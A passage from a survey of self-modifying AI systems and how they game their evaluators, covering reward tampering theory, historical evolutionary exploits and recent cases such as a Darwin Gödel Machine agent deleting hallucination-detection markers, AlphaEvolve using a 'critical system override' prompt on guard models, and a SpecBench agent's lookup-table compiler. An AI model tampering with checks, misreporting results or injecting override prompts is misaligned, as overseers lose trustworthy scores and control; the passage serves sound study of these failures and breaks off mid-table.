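3. Since the system accepts that whatever it can prove is true, it concludes that the bridge is safe.
4. The system has now shown that if S has a proof, the bridge is safe. That is exactly what S states, so the system has proved S.
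5. S therefore has a proof, and it follows from S that the bridge is safe.

These steps prove that the bridge is safe even though nobody has inspected it. They would also prove that a collapsing bridge is safe, or any other claim, so if a system fully trusts its own proofs, those proofs are no guide to what is true.

An agent can avoid this by trusting only successors with a weaker proof system. But each successor must then choose an even weaker one, which is a poor basis for long-term self-improvement. LessWrong's wiki entry *Tiling Agents* calls this difficulty the "Löbian obstacle" and describes an agent as "tiling" itself when it creates successors with similar goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013. They found technical ways around it but thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

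Schmidhuber's theorem is still true, since it covers only rewrites that the machine has already proved useful. But the obstacle makes those proofs harder to find. To prove that new code is useful, the machine may have to show that the new code's own proofs will lead to good rewrites, and it can't assume that they will.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason in probabilities. Such an agent can be 99% confident in its successor without claiming that the successor is never wrong. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties from one version to the next. Systems that test their successors also avoid the obstacle, although a test gives evidence only about the behaviour it covers.

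### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that can interfere with the process that rewards them. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward, from tampering with the information the program receives.

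Their running example is a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks. By mistake, the reward program initially gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also flip the two values itself by stepping on certain squares.

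With one diamond and two rocks, the rules give these rewards per step once the agent has finished.

| Agent | What it does | Reward it receives | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | sets both values to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its present reward function and foresees changes to it | avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
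| Uses its present reward function and ignores possible changes to it | lets the user correct it and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent in the middle row protects its goal by the same reasoning as the realistic chess agent. Unlike the chess agent's goal, this one is mistaken, so protecting it gives the user the worst result in the table. The agent in the bottom row resembles the ignorant chess agent. It doesn't plan for changes to its own reward function, which left the chess agent open to accidents but here lets the user fix the error. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

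Both designs need further assumptions, such as that others cannot inspect the agent's reward function. If they can, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the intended reward as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Such an agent would visit the user as soon as possible. But it might interrogate the user by force to learn more, or dismiss a valid correction because its model of the user's behavior is wrong.

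None of this stops an agent from tampering with the reward program's inputs. If the program counted diamonds through a camera, the agent could hold a picture of diamonds in front of the lens and get a false reward from an intact program. Everitt and colleagues propose separate design principles for this problem and argue that combining the principles removes the incentive for both forms of tampering.

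The same distinction applies to a self-editing coding agent, which could change either the script that calculates its pass rate or the test results that the script reads. Making the script read-only prevents only the first change. A program that memorises the test answers changes neither, and Everitt and colleagues do not count such gaming as tampering.

### Keeping the goal but losing the ability to learn

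A system could also keep its goal while rewriting itself into something that no longer learns reliably. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves a theorem about when this can happen. The theorem concerns capacity, which is how flexible a family of possible predictors is. One standard measure of capacity is the largest number of examples that the family can label correctly whatever the labels are.

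They illustrate the problem with a system that uses a polynomial to separate points on a line into two classes, and that may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its utility. A polynomial of degree d can match any labelling of d + 1 points. Suppose the system has 10 points whose labels came from coin flips. It can label all 10 correctly by degree 9 at the latest. Each increase that improves the fit looks like progress, but the system would be right only about half the time on new points labelled the same way.

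According to the theorem, a self-modifying system is guaranteed to learn from a limited sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the combined capacity of all the versions of itself it could produce under its own rules. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because each might contain a single predictor while all the versions together contain every possible predictor. Choosing among them is then as risky as choosing from one unlimited family. Changing the training method does not remove the guarantee if the family of predictors stays the same.

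Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. The system accepts an edit only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

The guarantee assumes that all data come from one unchanging source and that the validation data are independent of the training data. Real systems often violate these assumptions, as AIDE² did by letting its outer loop read the private scores. A system that exceeds the cap can still learn. Large neural networks have enough capacity to memorise random labels, yet they often do well on new data. The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed for every possible source of data, and real data are usually much easier to learn from than the worst case.

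*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to safety. Human feedback and other corrections work only if the system generalises from a limited number of them. If a system can freely rewrite how it learns and which edits it accepts, later corrections may have little effect. This is plausible, but the theorem shows only that a guarantee can disappear, not that self-editing systems tend to become harder to correct.

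### What applies to evolved agents

The theorems about keeping a goal concern agents that calculate with a utility function. In principle, any agent can be described as maximizing one. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 whenever the latest action is what the policy would have done. A coding agent that breaks its own editing tool could then be described as perfectly pursuing the goal of breaking that tool. Because a description like this can be given for any agent, it can't be used to predict what an agent will do.

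An agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine consists of a language model, prompts and tools, and its design doesn't require a formula for comparing possible future versions of itself. The language model might still reason in words about whether an edit fits its instructions, and protect a goal on that basis. Experiments would have to test whether evolved agents do this.

The difference between hedonistic and realistic agents still applies, but to the search as a whole. A fixed evaluator scores every new version by the original standard. If agents can edit the evaluator, each version is scored by whatever standard it has installed, so one that fakes a perfect pass rate is selected over one that has really improved. The search then behaves like the hedonistic chess agent, even though no version aimed for this result.

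Selection by a fixed evaluator preserves only what affects the score. Suppose an agent's code contains a permission check that no test covers, and each edit has a 2% chance of removing it. After 35 edits, about half of all lineages would have lost the check by chance. If removing it also made tasks easier, the check would disappear much sooner. A realistic agent that cared about permissions would have a reason to keep the check even if it did not improve the score.

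Tětek and colleagues' point about discounting has a parallel here too. Damage that an edit causes only after the tests have finished doesn't affect the score. An agent might adopt a memory system that works well for 60 tasks and then fills up with misleading notes, and a 60-task test would favour it.

Evolved agents may be easier to correct than the realistic agent, since an agent with no explicit goal has no goal to defend. But selection can have a similar effect to resistance. If operators regularly inspect the archive and delete the versions they catch cheating, the cheating versions that remain will tend to be the hardest to catch.

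## Case reports: searches that exploited their evaluators

Evolutionary searches exploited faulty evaluators long before language models wrote the candidates. For years researchers mostly shared these stories informally, because such surprises rarely fit into a standard scientific paper. Joel Lehman, a co-inventor of novelty search, and many co-authors gathered and fact-checked first-hand accounts from the experimenters for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

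### A simulator, a repair tool and a test chamber

In the early 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from jointed blocks, selecting them for swimming speed or jump height. His simulator calculated movement in short time steps, using a simple method that assumes speeds stay constant within each step. The errors are tiny for slow movements but grow quickly for fast ones. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, this method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, where ω is the rate of swinging in radians per second and h is the length of the step in seconds. The part gains 0.01% more energy per step when ωh is 0.01, and 25% when ωh is 0.5.

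Some of Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which gave them free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Others, selected for jumping, knocked two corners of their bodies together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims fixed both bugs, and later creatures' movements obeyed the laws of physics. He wrote in 1994 that evolving creatures will inevitably find any such energy leak, and that evolution is therefore an amusing but not very practical way to debug a simulator.

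GenProg, a program repair tool by Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and others, mutates a faulty program and keeps the versions that do better on a set of tests. In one experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the reference files. The comparison code treated the missing files as a match, so it gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers.

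This exploit affected the whole population without being inherited, because a single candidate ruined the evaluator for every program. Once every program had the top score, selection could no longer distinguish between them. Using a fresh copy of the files for each test would have contained the damage. GenProg also found loopholes that didn't involve changing any files. It produced a sorting program that always returned an empty list, because the tests checked only that the output was in order. Under a limit on processor time, it produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time.

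The third case comes from Avida, a platform for digital evolution. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes a digital organism as a short program with its own virtual processor. The organism reproduces by copying its instructions one at a time into new memory, and copying errors are its mutations. It can also read numbers from its environment and do calculations with them. Organisms compete for memory and processor time, so those that copy themselves faster take over.

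Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study evolution without any improvement in copying speed. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady at first, but then began to rise again.

Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so they looked dead in the test and copied quickly everywhere else. He changed the test to draw its inputs at random, as in the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that performed the speed-boosting calculations only some of the time. An organism that performs them half the time has an even chance of looking slow in the test, and if it survives, it still copies faster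 on average than its parent. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking speeds along each lineage in the normal environment and deleting any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

An Avida organism is far too simple to plan a deception. The test removed organisms that replicated quickly while being tested and left those that didn't. So, at least in evolved systems, behaving differently under testing is weak evidence of intent. It is still a serious problem, because a test that selects in this way becomes a worse and worse measure of behaviour outside it.

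### A rule that took credit for others' discoveries

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, an early relative of today's self-modifying agents, around 1980. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for finding interesting concepts, and could also write new heuristics and change old ones. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery.

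Lenat reported in 1983 that one of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote soon reached a worth of 999, about the highest possible. His team was excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. They watched it closely and found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

The rule had altered the records that determined its score. Lenat found this kind of exploit hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Similarly, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrite their own code but not the code that picks parents and fills the archive.

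EURISKO also produced a heuristic for deleting every heuristic the machine had written, on the grounds that they were all terrible. By luck, EURISKO used this heuristic early on to delete the heuristic itself, before it could do much harm. The case shows that a self-modifying system can damage its own machinery without raising any score.

### An editable time limit and a leftover answer

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI presented in 2024, uses language models to generate research ideas, write and run code for experiments, and write papers about the results. Its developers set a time limit on experiments. When experiments took too long, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept launching itself until someone intervened. In a third, it saved a copy of the model at every training step, which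 used nearly a terabyte of storage.

Raising the time limit is a borderline case of reward hacking. A longer experiment could still be sound, and a human programmer allowed to edit the script might well have done the same. But the developers meant the limit as a constraint, and they had left it where the system could edit it. They recommended isolating such systems from the rest of the computer and restricting their internet access and storage. The system's ability to edit code was also useful. One of the developers' templates failed to create the folder for its results, and every run that produced a paper from that template had found and fixed the mistake.

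Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, announced in February 2025, caused more embarrassment. It used evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, and released an archive of more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

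Within about a day, outsiders who tested the kernels found serious errors. One kernel with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was three times slower than PyTorch. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had benchmarked the code twice and got very different results, which should have been a warning.

The fault was in how the evaluator handled memory. It first ran the PyTorch version to get the correct answer, then ran the new kernel and compared the two outputs. A kernel that allocated memory for its output without clearing it could be given memory that still held the correct answer. It could then skip most of the calculation, pass the comparison and finish in almost no time.

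Sakana acknowledged that its system had found this exploit and others in the benchmark's tasks, apologised, and said it would revise the paper. Later in 2025 its researchers published a sturdier benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel under a wider range of conditions and uses language models to screen out faulty kernels before the hardware tests. The correction was quick largely because Sakana had released its kernels, which gave outsiders far more to check than the average speed-up alone would have.

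### The "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve

In their work on 67 mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in how they had set up a problem instead of solving it. For example, some evaluators checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere, and others relied on cheap language models that made mistakes.

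Georgiev and colleagues met the first kind on the first problem they tried, which asks for a function that scores well on a formula made of integrals (areas under curves). A computer usually estimates an integral by sampling the function at many points and adding up the results, so it can miss a large area under a tall, thin spike between two sample points. When AlphaEvolve could propose any function, it "always eventually" found a highly irregular one that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score. They say they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed width, because an evaluator can calculate the area under these exactly by adding up rectangles.

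### A curve between sampled points

The clearest example of a repair comes from a problem about networks. The problem is to find how low the triangle density of a very large network can be for each value of its edge density ρ. Edge density is the share of all pairs of points that are linked, and triangle density is the share of all triples in which all three points are linked to each other.

If the network consists of two equal groups, with each node linked to every node in the other group and none in its own, half of all pairs have a link and there are no triangles. With three equal groups linked the same way, the edge density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9, or about 0.222. Mathematicians already knew the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density in between, so this problem tested AlphaEvolve against a known answer.

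AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each one's triangle density against its edge density, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath. A smaller area scored better. This method assumes that every point on a line between two achievable points is also achievable. But the true curve bulges upwards between the two networks above, so the straight line between them passes through combinations of densities that no network can have.

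AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. Georgiev and colleagues noticed the error because the resulting area was smaller than the area under the known optimal curve.

They repaired the evaluator with two facts. The minimum triangle density never falls as edge density rises, and it never rises more than three times as fast. Writing C(ρ) for the minimum, this means that for any ρ ≤ ρ′,

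C(ρ) ≤ C(ρ′) ≤ C(ρ) + 3(ρ′ − ρ)

From each of AlphaEvolve's points, the new evaluator draws a horizontal line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right. It then measures the area under all of these lines. The next table shows the results of both versions of the evaluator for the two networks above, at the end points and halfway between them.

| Edge density | True minimum | Straight line | Repaired bound |
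|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.583 | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

At the halfway point, the straight line gives 0.111, which is lower than any network can reach. The repaired version uses the lower of two bounds there. The horizontal line from the right-hand point gives 0.222, and the sloping line from the left-hand point gives 3 × 0.083 = 0.25, so it uses 0.222. Improving on this requires a real network with fewer triangles at a density near 0.583.

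The repaired score is still an approximation, and at the halfway point it is less accurate than the straight line was. But its errors always count against the candidate, so no arrangement of points can score better than the true optimum. With this evaluator, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve. Designers of other evaluators could use the same method wherever they know a limit on how fast a quantity can change between test points.

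Georgiev and colleagues had hidden the nature of this problem to make it harder. They told AlphaEvolve only that it had to find 100 lists of numbers, so it could not know that the space between the points mattered. "Cheating" here refers only to the effect on the score and does not imply a motive.

### Guards that a prompt could override

Faults in language models used as evaluators led to a different kind of exploit. For one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues invented a logic puzzle with three guards in front of three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The prizes are $0, $100 and $110. AlphaEvolve had to evolve a program that asks the guards two yes-or-no questions and then opens a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

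AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. The strategy averaged only $83, because the cheap models got confused by questions of the form "If I asked you whether P is true, would you say yes?" Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's language model then wrote a proposal to abandon the puzzle's rules, which included the words "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". AlphaEvolve scored the full $110 with a question that contained an announcement of a critical system override and an order for the guard to answer truthfully from then on.

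In this case, the search first found a correct answer, but the evaluator wrongly marked it down. That error created much of the pressure towards the exploit, so more reliable guards might have ended the search at the correct answer. The model also described its plan openly, which makes this case better evidence of a deliberate exploit than the network problem.

In a related experiment, AlphaEvolve had to guess hidden mathematical functions and could pay to question a cheap language model that had access to them but was instructed not to reveal them. The best programs worded their questions so that the model revealed the formula. Georgiev and colleagues used a simpler fix here, limiting the model's replies to "yes" and "no". This stopped the model from revealing formulas, but it still often answered difficult questions incorrectly.

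In late 2025 guidance on AI evaluations, the US standards agency NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke a stated rule or should have recognized the violation. By that definition, the network problem and the guards are both cheating. The definition works well for deciding whether a score is valid, but predicting how a system would behave with a real user requires distinguishing the two cases.

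A surprising score can also be correct. On a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve could not confirm a boundary that Georgiev and colleagues believed was exact. When they examined its results, they found that they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. They proposed two new inequalities based on AlphaEvolve's answer, and another mathematician later proved both.

### The hallucination test in the Darwin Gödel Machine

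AlphaEvolve's exploits left the evaluator and the search rules as people had written them. In one case from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), an agent changed its own code so that the evaluator no longer had the information it needed.

The language model behind the DGM's agents sometimes hallucinated tool use. It would write that it had run a program's tests and produce a realistic log of the results without having run anything. Later steps could then rely on the invented log as if the tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM in a side experiment to reduce this problem. The evaluator gave each agent a score of up to 2.0 on three tasks. It checked for invented tool use using special markers that the agent's code wrote into the log when the agent used a tool.

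Over 150 iterations, the best honest agent scored 1.67. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The agent could still invent results, but without the markers the evaluator could no longer detect them.

If each task is worth up to two whole points, the two scores differ by only one point, since 1.67 is five points out of six and 2.0 is all six. A search that picked its winner by score alone would still have chosen the agent with the broken detector. Zhang and colleagues found the problem by reading the agent's changes, which they could do because the DGM keeps the code of every agent in the archive.

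The agent tampered with the evaluator's inputs, so a read-only scoring script would not have stopped it. A safer design would record tool calls in a separate program that the agent cannot edit, instead of relying on the agent's own logs.

The experiment also doesn't show why the agent removed the markers. It would have earned the same score if it had removed them for another reason, such as tidying the log. The instruction to leave the markers alone makes an innocent explanation less likely, but language models sometimes overlook instructions.

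Zhang and colleagues say that hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the code that checked for hallucinations, which implies that some hacking still occurred when the code was hidden.

### Exact arithmetic and formal proof

In mathematics, designers can often close a loophole by making the evaluator exact. Most programs use floating-point numbers, which keep only about 16 significant digits, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. These rounding errors are harmless until a search selects for them. Rational arithmetic avoids them by storing numbers as exact fractions, but it is much slower. On a problem about the uncertainty principle, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast floating-point evaluator, which they call "leaky", and a slower one that used rational arithmetic. A sensible compromise is to use a fast evaluator during the search and an exact one to check the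 best candidates.

Researchers can also forbid solutions in the region where the evaluator is unreliable. In one problem, the goal is to find infinitely long cylinders that all touch each other. Two nearly parallel cylinders might meet extremely far away, where rounding errors are large, so Georgiev and colleagues required all contacts to lie inside a fixed cube. This could exclude some valid answers, but it removes an easy way to exploit rounding errors.

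Formal proof is a stronger check, because a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. AlphaProof produced such a proof for the Kakeya construction in three dimensions, so confidence in that result doesn't depend on the evaluator that guided the search. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed values, so people had to check the argument by hand. Formal proof is out of reach for some results even in pure mathematics, so it offers little for most software and nothing yet for a claim like "this agent is a better programmer".

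### Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users

Users with less exact goals need other precautions. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns AlphaEvolve's users about three risks. If the score is a weighted sum of several measures, the search may raise one and neglect the rest, in which case the document recommends reducing that measure's weight and trying again. If the score subtracts a penalty for breaking a constraint, the search may still favor programs that break it. Programs may also exploit the evaluator directly, for example through rounding errors or leaked test data. For this last risk, the document recommends fixing the random seeds during the search and testing the winners on held-out data afterwards.

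Suppose, for example, that breaking a constraint by one unit adds 50 to the raw score and subtracts a penalty of 10. The program gains 40 by breaking it. The penalty must exceed 50 for the program to score higher by staying within the constraint, and Google advises users to raise the penalty substantially.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* nevertheless recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints. If every invalid program gets the same terrible score, the scores don't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. A program that passes four tests out of five should score 0.8. This partial credit guides the search, but it also means an invalid program can get the top score. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this in a packing problem by letting shapes overlap during the search, with a penalty high enough that no locally best arrangement could contain an overlap. Where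 designers can't guarantee this, they can use penalties during the search and reject every invalid program at the end.

Google also lists five general checks. The right-hand columns compare them with the cases above.

| Check | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reject programs that use functions for reaching the operating system or inspecting other code | deleted reference files, as with GenProg | irregular functions that exploit an estimated integral |
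| Confirm that nothing outside the editable part has changed | an edit to a time limit stored there | exploits from within the editable part |
| Run each program twice on the same input | scores that depend on a lucky random draw | an exploit that works every time |
| Be suspicious of programs that finish in microseconds | a memorised answer | an exploit that takes a normal amount of time |
| Keep the scoring code in a file that the language model cannot see | changes written to suit that code | exploits found by trial and error |

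The last check fits what Zhang and colleagues observed in the DGM. But GenProg and the Avida organisms couldn't read any scoring code, and AlphaEvolve had no information about what the network problem represented. Selection on the score was enough to produce the exploits in all three cases. Hiding the code removes one route to an exploit, probably an important one for language models, but a search can still find the evaluator's weaknesses from the scores.

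Held-out tests can also miss a fault in the evaluator's code, because it affects old and new cases alike. If Sakana had tested its kernels on new calculations with the same faulty memory handling, many of them might have passed again. The outsiders found the error because they timed and checked the kernels with their own code. Held-out tests also require that the system cannot find the answers. NIST reports that some agents on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that the DGM used, found information about later versions of the code in the project's stored history. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

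### The runs that nobody counts

These exploits come from very different systems, including some with no language model. But nobody counted the runs in which the search found nothing to exploit, so ten published exploits might come from 20 runs or from 20,000. Lehman and his co-authors asked for surprising stories, so their collection left out uneventful runs. Georgiev and colleagues are unusually open about their failures and list every problem they tried, but they don't say how many runs they made on each or how many of those ended in an exploit. The closest they come to giving a rate is their remark that AlphaEvolve "always eventually" found an exploit, which applies to a single faulty evaluator.

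The published cases probably understate how many exploits go unnoticed. People noticed most of these exploits because the result was absurd, such as a 150-fold speed-up, an area smaller than the known minimum or a perfect score for a broken program. A kernel that gained a false 5% would have attracted much less attention, and on an open problem there is no known optimum to expose a score that is slightly too good. The cases probably also overstate how often a typical run goes wrong, and nobody can tell from them alone which error is larger.

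Case reports also cannot show what makes exploits more likely. The DGM's agents hacked more often when the checking code was visible, but showing that visibility was the cause would require repeated runs with the code visible and with it hidden, keeping everything else the same and counting every outcome.

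## Experiments: whether self-modification increases reward hacking

Experiments can measure how often agents hack their rewards, which case reports leave unknown. An ideal experiment would take many copies of one agent, let half of them rewrite their own code, and compare how often each half hacks on new tasks. The closest evidence so far is a set of measurements on AIDE², the system whose outer loop rewrites a research agent and keeps a rewrite only if it scores better on private data.

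### Kernels that are fast only in the test

Srikanth and colleagues had the agents write GPU kernels, a kind of task that AIDE² had not used to select them. An agent had 20 steps to write a kernel that could replace a standard PyTorch operation. The proxy score was the kernel's speed-up over PyTorch when run by itself on a fixed input. Because people want fast kernels for real models, the researchers also put the finished kernels into programs that train a language model or one of two kinds of image model, and measured the speed-up there.

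A kernel counted as a hack if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast as PyTorch in isolation but, in training, either crashed or kept less than half of the speed-up. If "half" refers to the gain over PyTorch, a kernel that is 50% faster in isolation must be at least 25% faster in training to avoid being counted as a hack. The last column of the table converts the percentages into counts.

| Agent | Hacking rate | Hacks in 38 pairs of kernel and model |
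|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Best agent at step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Best agent at step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Production agent built by people | 39% | 15 |

The hacking rate fell a long way, but the sample is small. The drop from 21 hacks to 12 would have borderline statistical significance even if all 38 pairs were independent, and pairs that share a kernel are not. The final agent's lead over the human-built one is only three pairs, which could easily be luck. The figures also cover a single lineage, as Srikanth and colleagues give no hacking rates for AIDE²'s two other complete runs.

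The scoring rule detects a shortfall but not its cause. It could therefore count a kernel as a hack when an agent honestly tuned it for the size of the test input and the gain disappeared at the other sizes a model uses. An agent whose kernels never beat PyTorch by more than 2% would have a hacking rate of zero, so a falling rate could mean either fewer speed-ups or more genuine ones.

Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites lowered the rate, but they suggest that some safeguards in the final agent may be responsible. One is a fixed instruction in every coding prompt, which warns the model that a hidden test will decide its score and tells it to prefer robust solutions. Another asks the model to try again if it returns fewer than 40 characters of code. The instruction seems the more likely cause, since it applies directly to kernels that only look fast. If so, adding a sentence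 to an ordinary agent's prompt could provide much of the benefit.

The design of AIDE² also discouraged reward hacking, because a rewrite that improved only an agent's public scores gained nothing. The result therefore provides little evidence about systems in which agents can see the score used to select them.

### A repair that raised the score

During the main run, AIDE² also encountered a broken evaluator. The held-out scoring script failed a whole task if a single test case failed, so a program that handled 19 of 20 cases correctly would score zero instead of 95%. The agent described its patch as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode".

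Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. It did, but the bug had been lowering the agent's score, so the honest fix also raised its score. A bug that inflated scores would have been a harder test.

Two other systems have faced something closer to that test, with different results. Luo and colleagues' model repaired an evaluator that gave invalid circle packings huge scores, but they had rewarded the model for agreeing with an outside evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination test had no such reward, and one agent got a perfect score by disabling the detector. In both cases, and in that of AIDE², the edit raised the system's reward, whether it improved the evaluator or broke it. A dishonest patch to the AIDE² scoring script could also have raised the reward by counting failed cases as passes.

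### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when selection uses scores that agents can see. It tested coding agents that build a program over many rounds. The agents don't rewrite themselves, but the study covers about 2,000 runs, enough to show how hacking varies with the task.

Each of the 30 tasks has a written specification, a set of visible tests and a set of held-out tests. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the held-out tests combine the same features as a real user would. For a database, separate visible tests check that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might run one query that does all three. The specification requires features to work together, so the held-out tests add no new requirements. Each task also has a reference program that passes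 every test.

The measure of hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One database program passed all its visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, so Δ was 65 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues measured a task's length by the number of lines in its reference program. The programs range from about 1,500 lines for one that reads JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 for the core of an operating system. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines. On tasks over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test but none of the held-out ones.

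The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in task length. The longest task is about 73 times as long as the shortest, so the trend implies a rise of 27 × log₁₀ 73, or about 50 points, between them. Task length explains only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

The worst case came from a task to write a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. The agent ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the computer, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search selected the lookup table over the genuine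 compiler because it used only the visible scores.

Such blatant exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts failed when they had to share information. The database program with the 65-point gap could join tables and could group rows, but it couldn't group rows by a column that came from a join.

The gap measures how much the visible score overstates a program's quality, but it doesn't show whether the cause is cheating or unfinished work. Zhao and colleagues say that any positive gap reflects an agent gaming the visible tests, and that is too broad. Making features work together is harder than building each one, so an honest programmer short of time would leave a gap too. Some of the gap's growth with length must come from the difficulty of getting large programs right.

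### Evolving the evaluator too

AIDE² and the SpecBench searches score every candidate by fixed criteria. If agents gradually learn to satisfy an evaluator without doing good work, one remedy is to keep improving the evaluator. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, first published in June 2026) describes a system that does this. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system can also handle tasks that have no automatic test, such as writing scientific papers.

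It searches the way the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, picking parents by the success of their whole clade. Each entry in the archive contains task agents, evaluators that judge their work, and a meta agent that can edit everything in the entry, including itself. An external dataset, called the anchor, holds examples that people or tests have already judged, such as papers with known accept or reject decisions.

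1. Freeze. The system fixes one evaluator for each job that needs one.
2. Search. It creates and tests new task agents, using the frozen evaluator to score their work. It also creates new evaluators and scores them by how often they agree with the anchor.
3. Compare. At each checkpoint, it compares the frozen evaluator with its challengers on the anchor. Each checkpoint comes after twice as many tests as the last.
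4. Promote. The evaluator with the highest estimated accuracy takes over. In a tie, the old one stays.
5. Erase. After a change, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents and rescores them only when the search returns to them.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The estimate in step 4 is deliberately cautious. If an evaluator has judged S examples correctly and F incorrectly, its estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. For example, an evaluator that is right 9 times out of 10 gets an estimate of about 0.64, while one that is right 80 times out of 100 gets about 0.73. The second ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy because it has been tested on more examples.

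Iacob and colleagues prove a modest guarantee about promotion. Let Q be an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate is within η of it. Then

Q(new evaluator) ≥ Q(old evaluator) − 2η

If estimates are off by at most 3 percentage points, a change of evaluator can lower accuracy on the anchor by at most 6 percentage points. However, the rule sets no fixed standard for a challenger, which only has to beat the current evaluator.

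Step 5 deals with inflated scores that stay in an archive after someone fixes the evaluator. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, the ranking of agents hardly changed after the system switched to a new evaluator. As old scores piled up, the system eventually stopped replacing evaluators.

### Fixed evaluators against evolving ones

For comparison, Iacob and colleagues ran the same kind of search with fixed evaluators. The table shows how the best agent from each kind of search did on held-out tasks. For the two programming benchmarks, it lists numbers of tasks, calculated from their percentages.

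| Job | Measure | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
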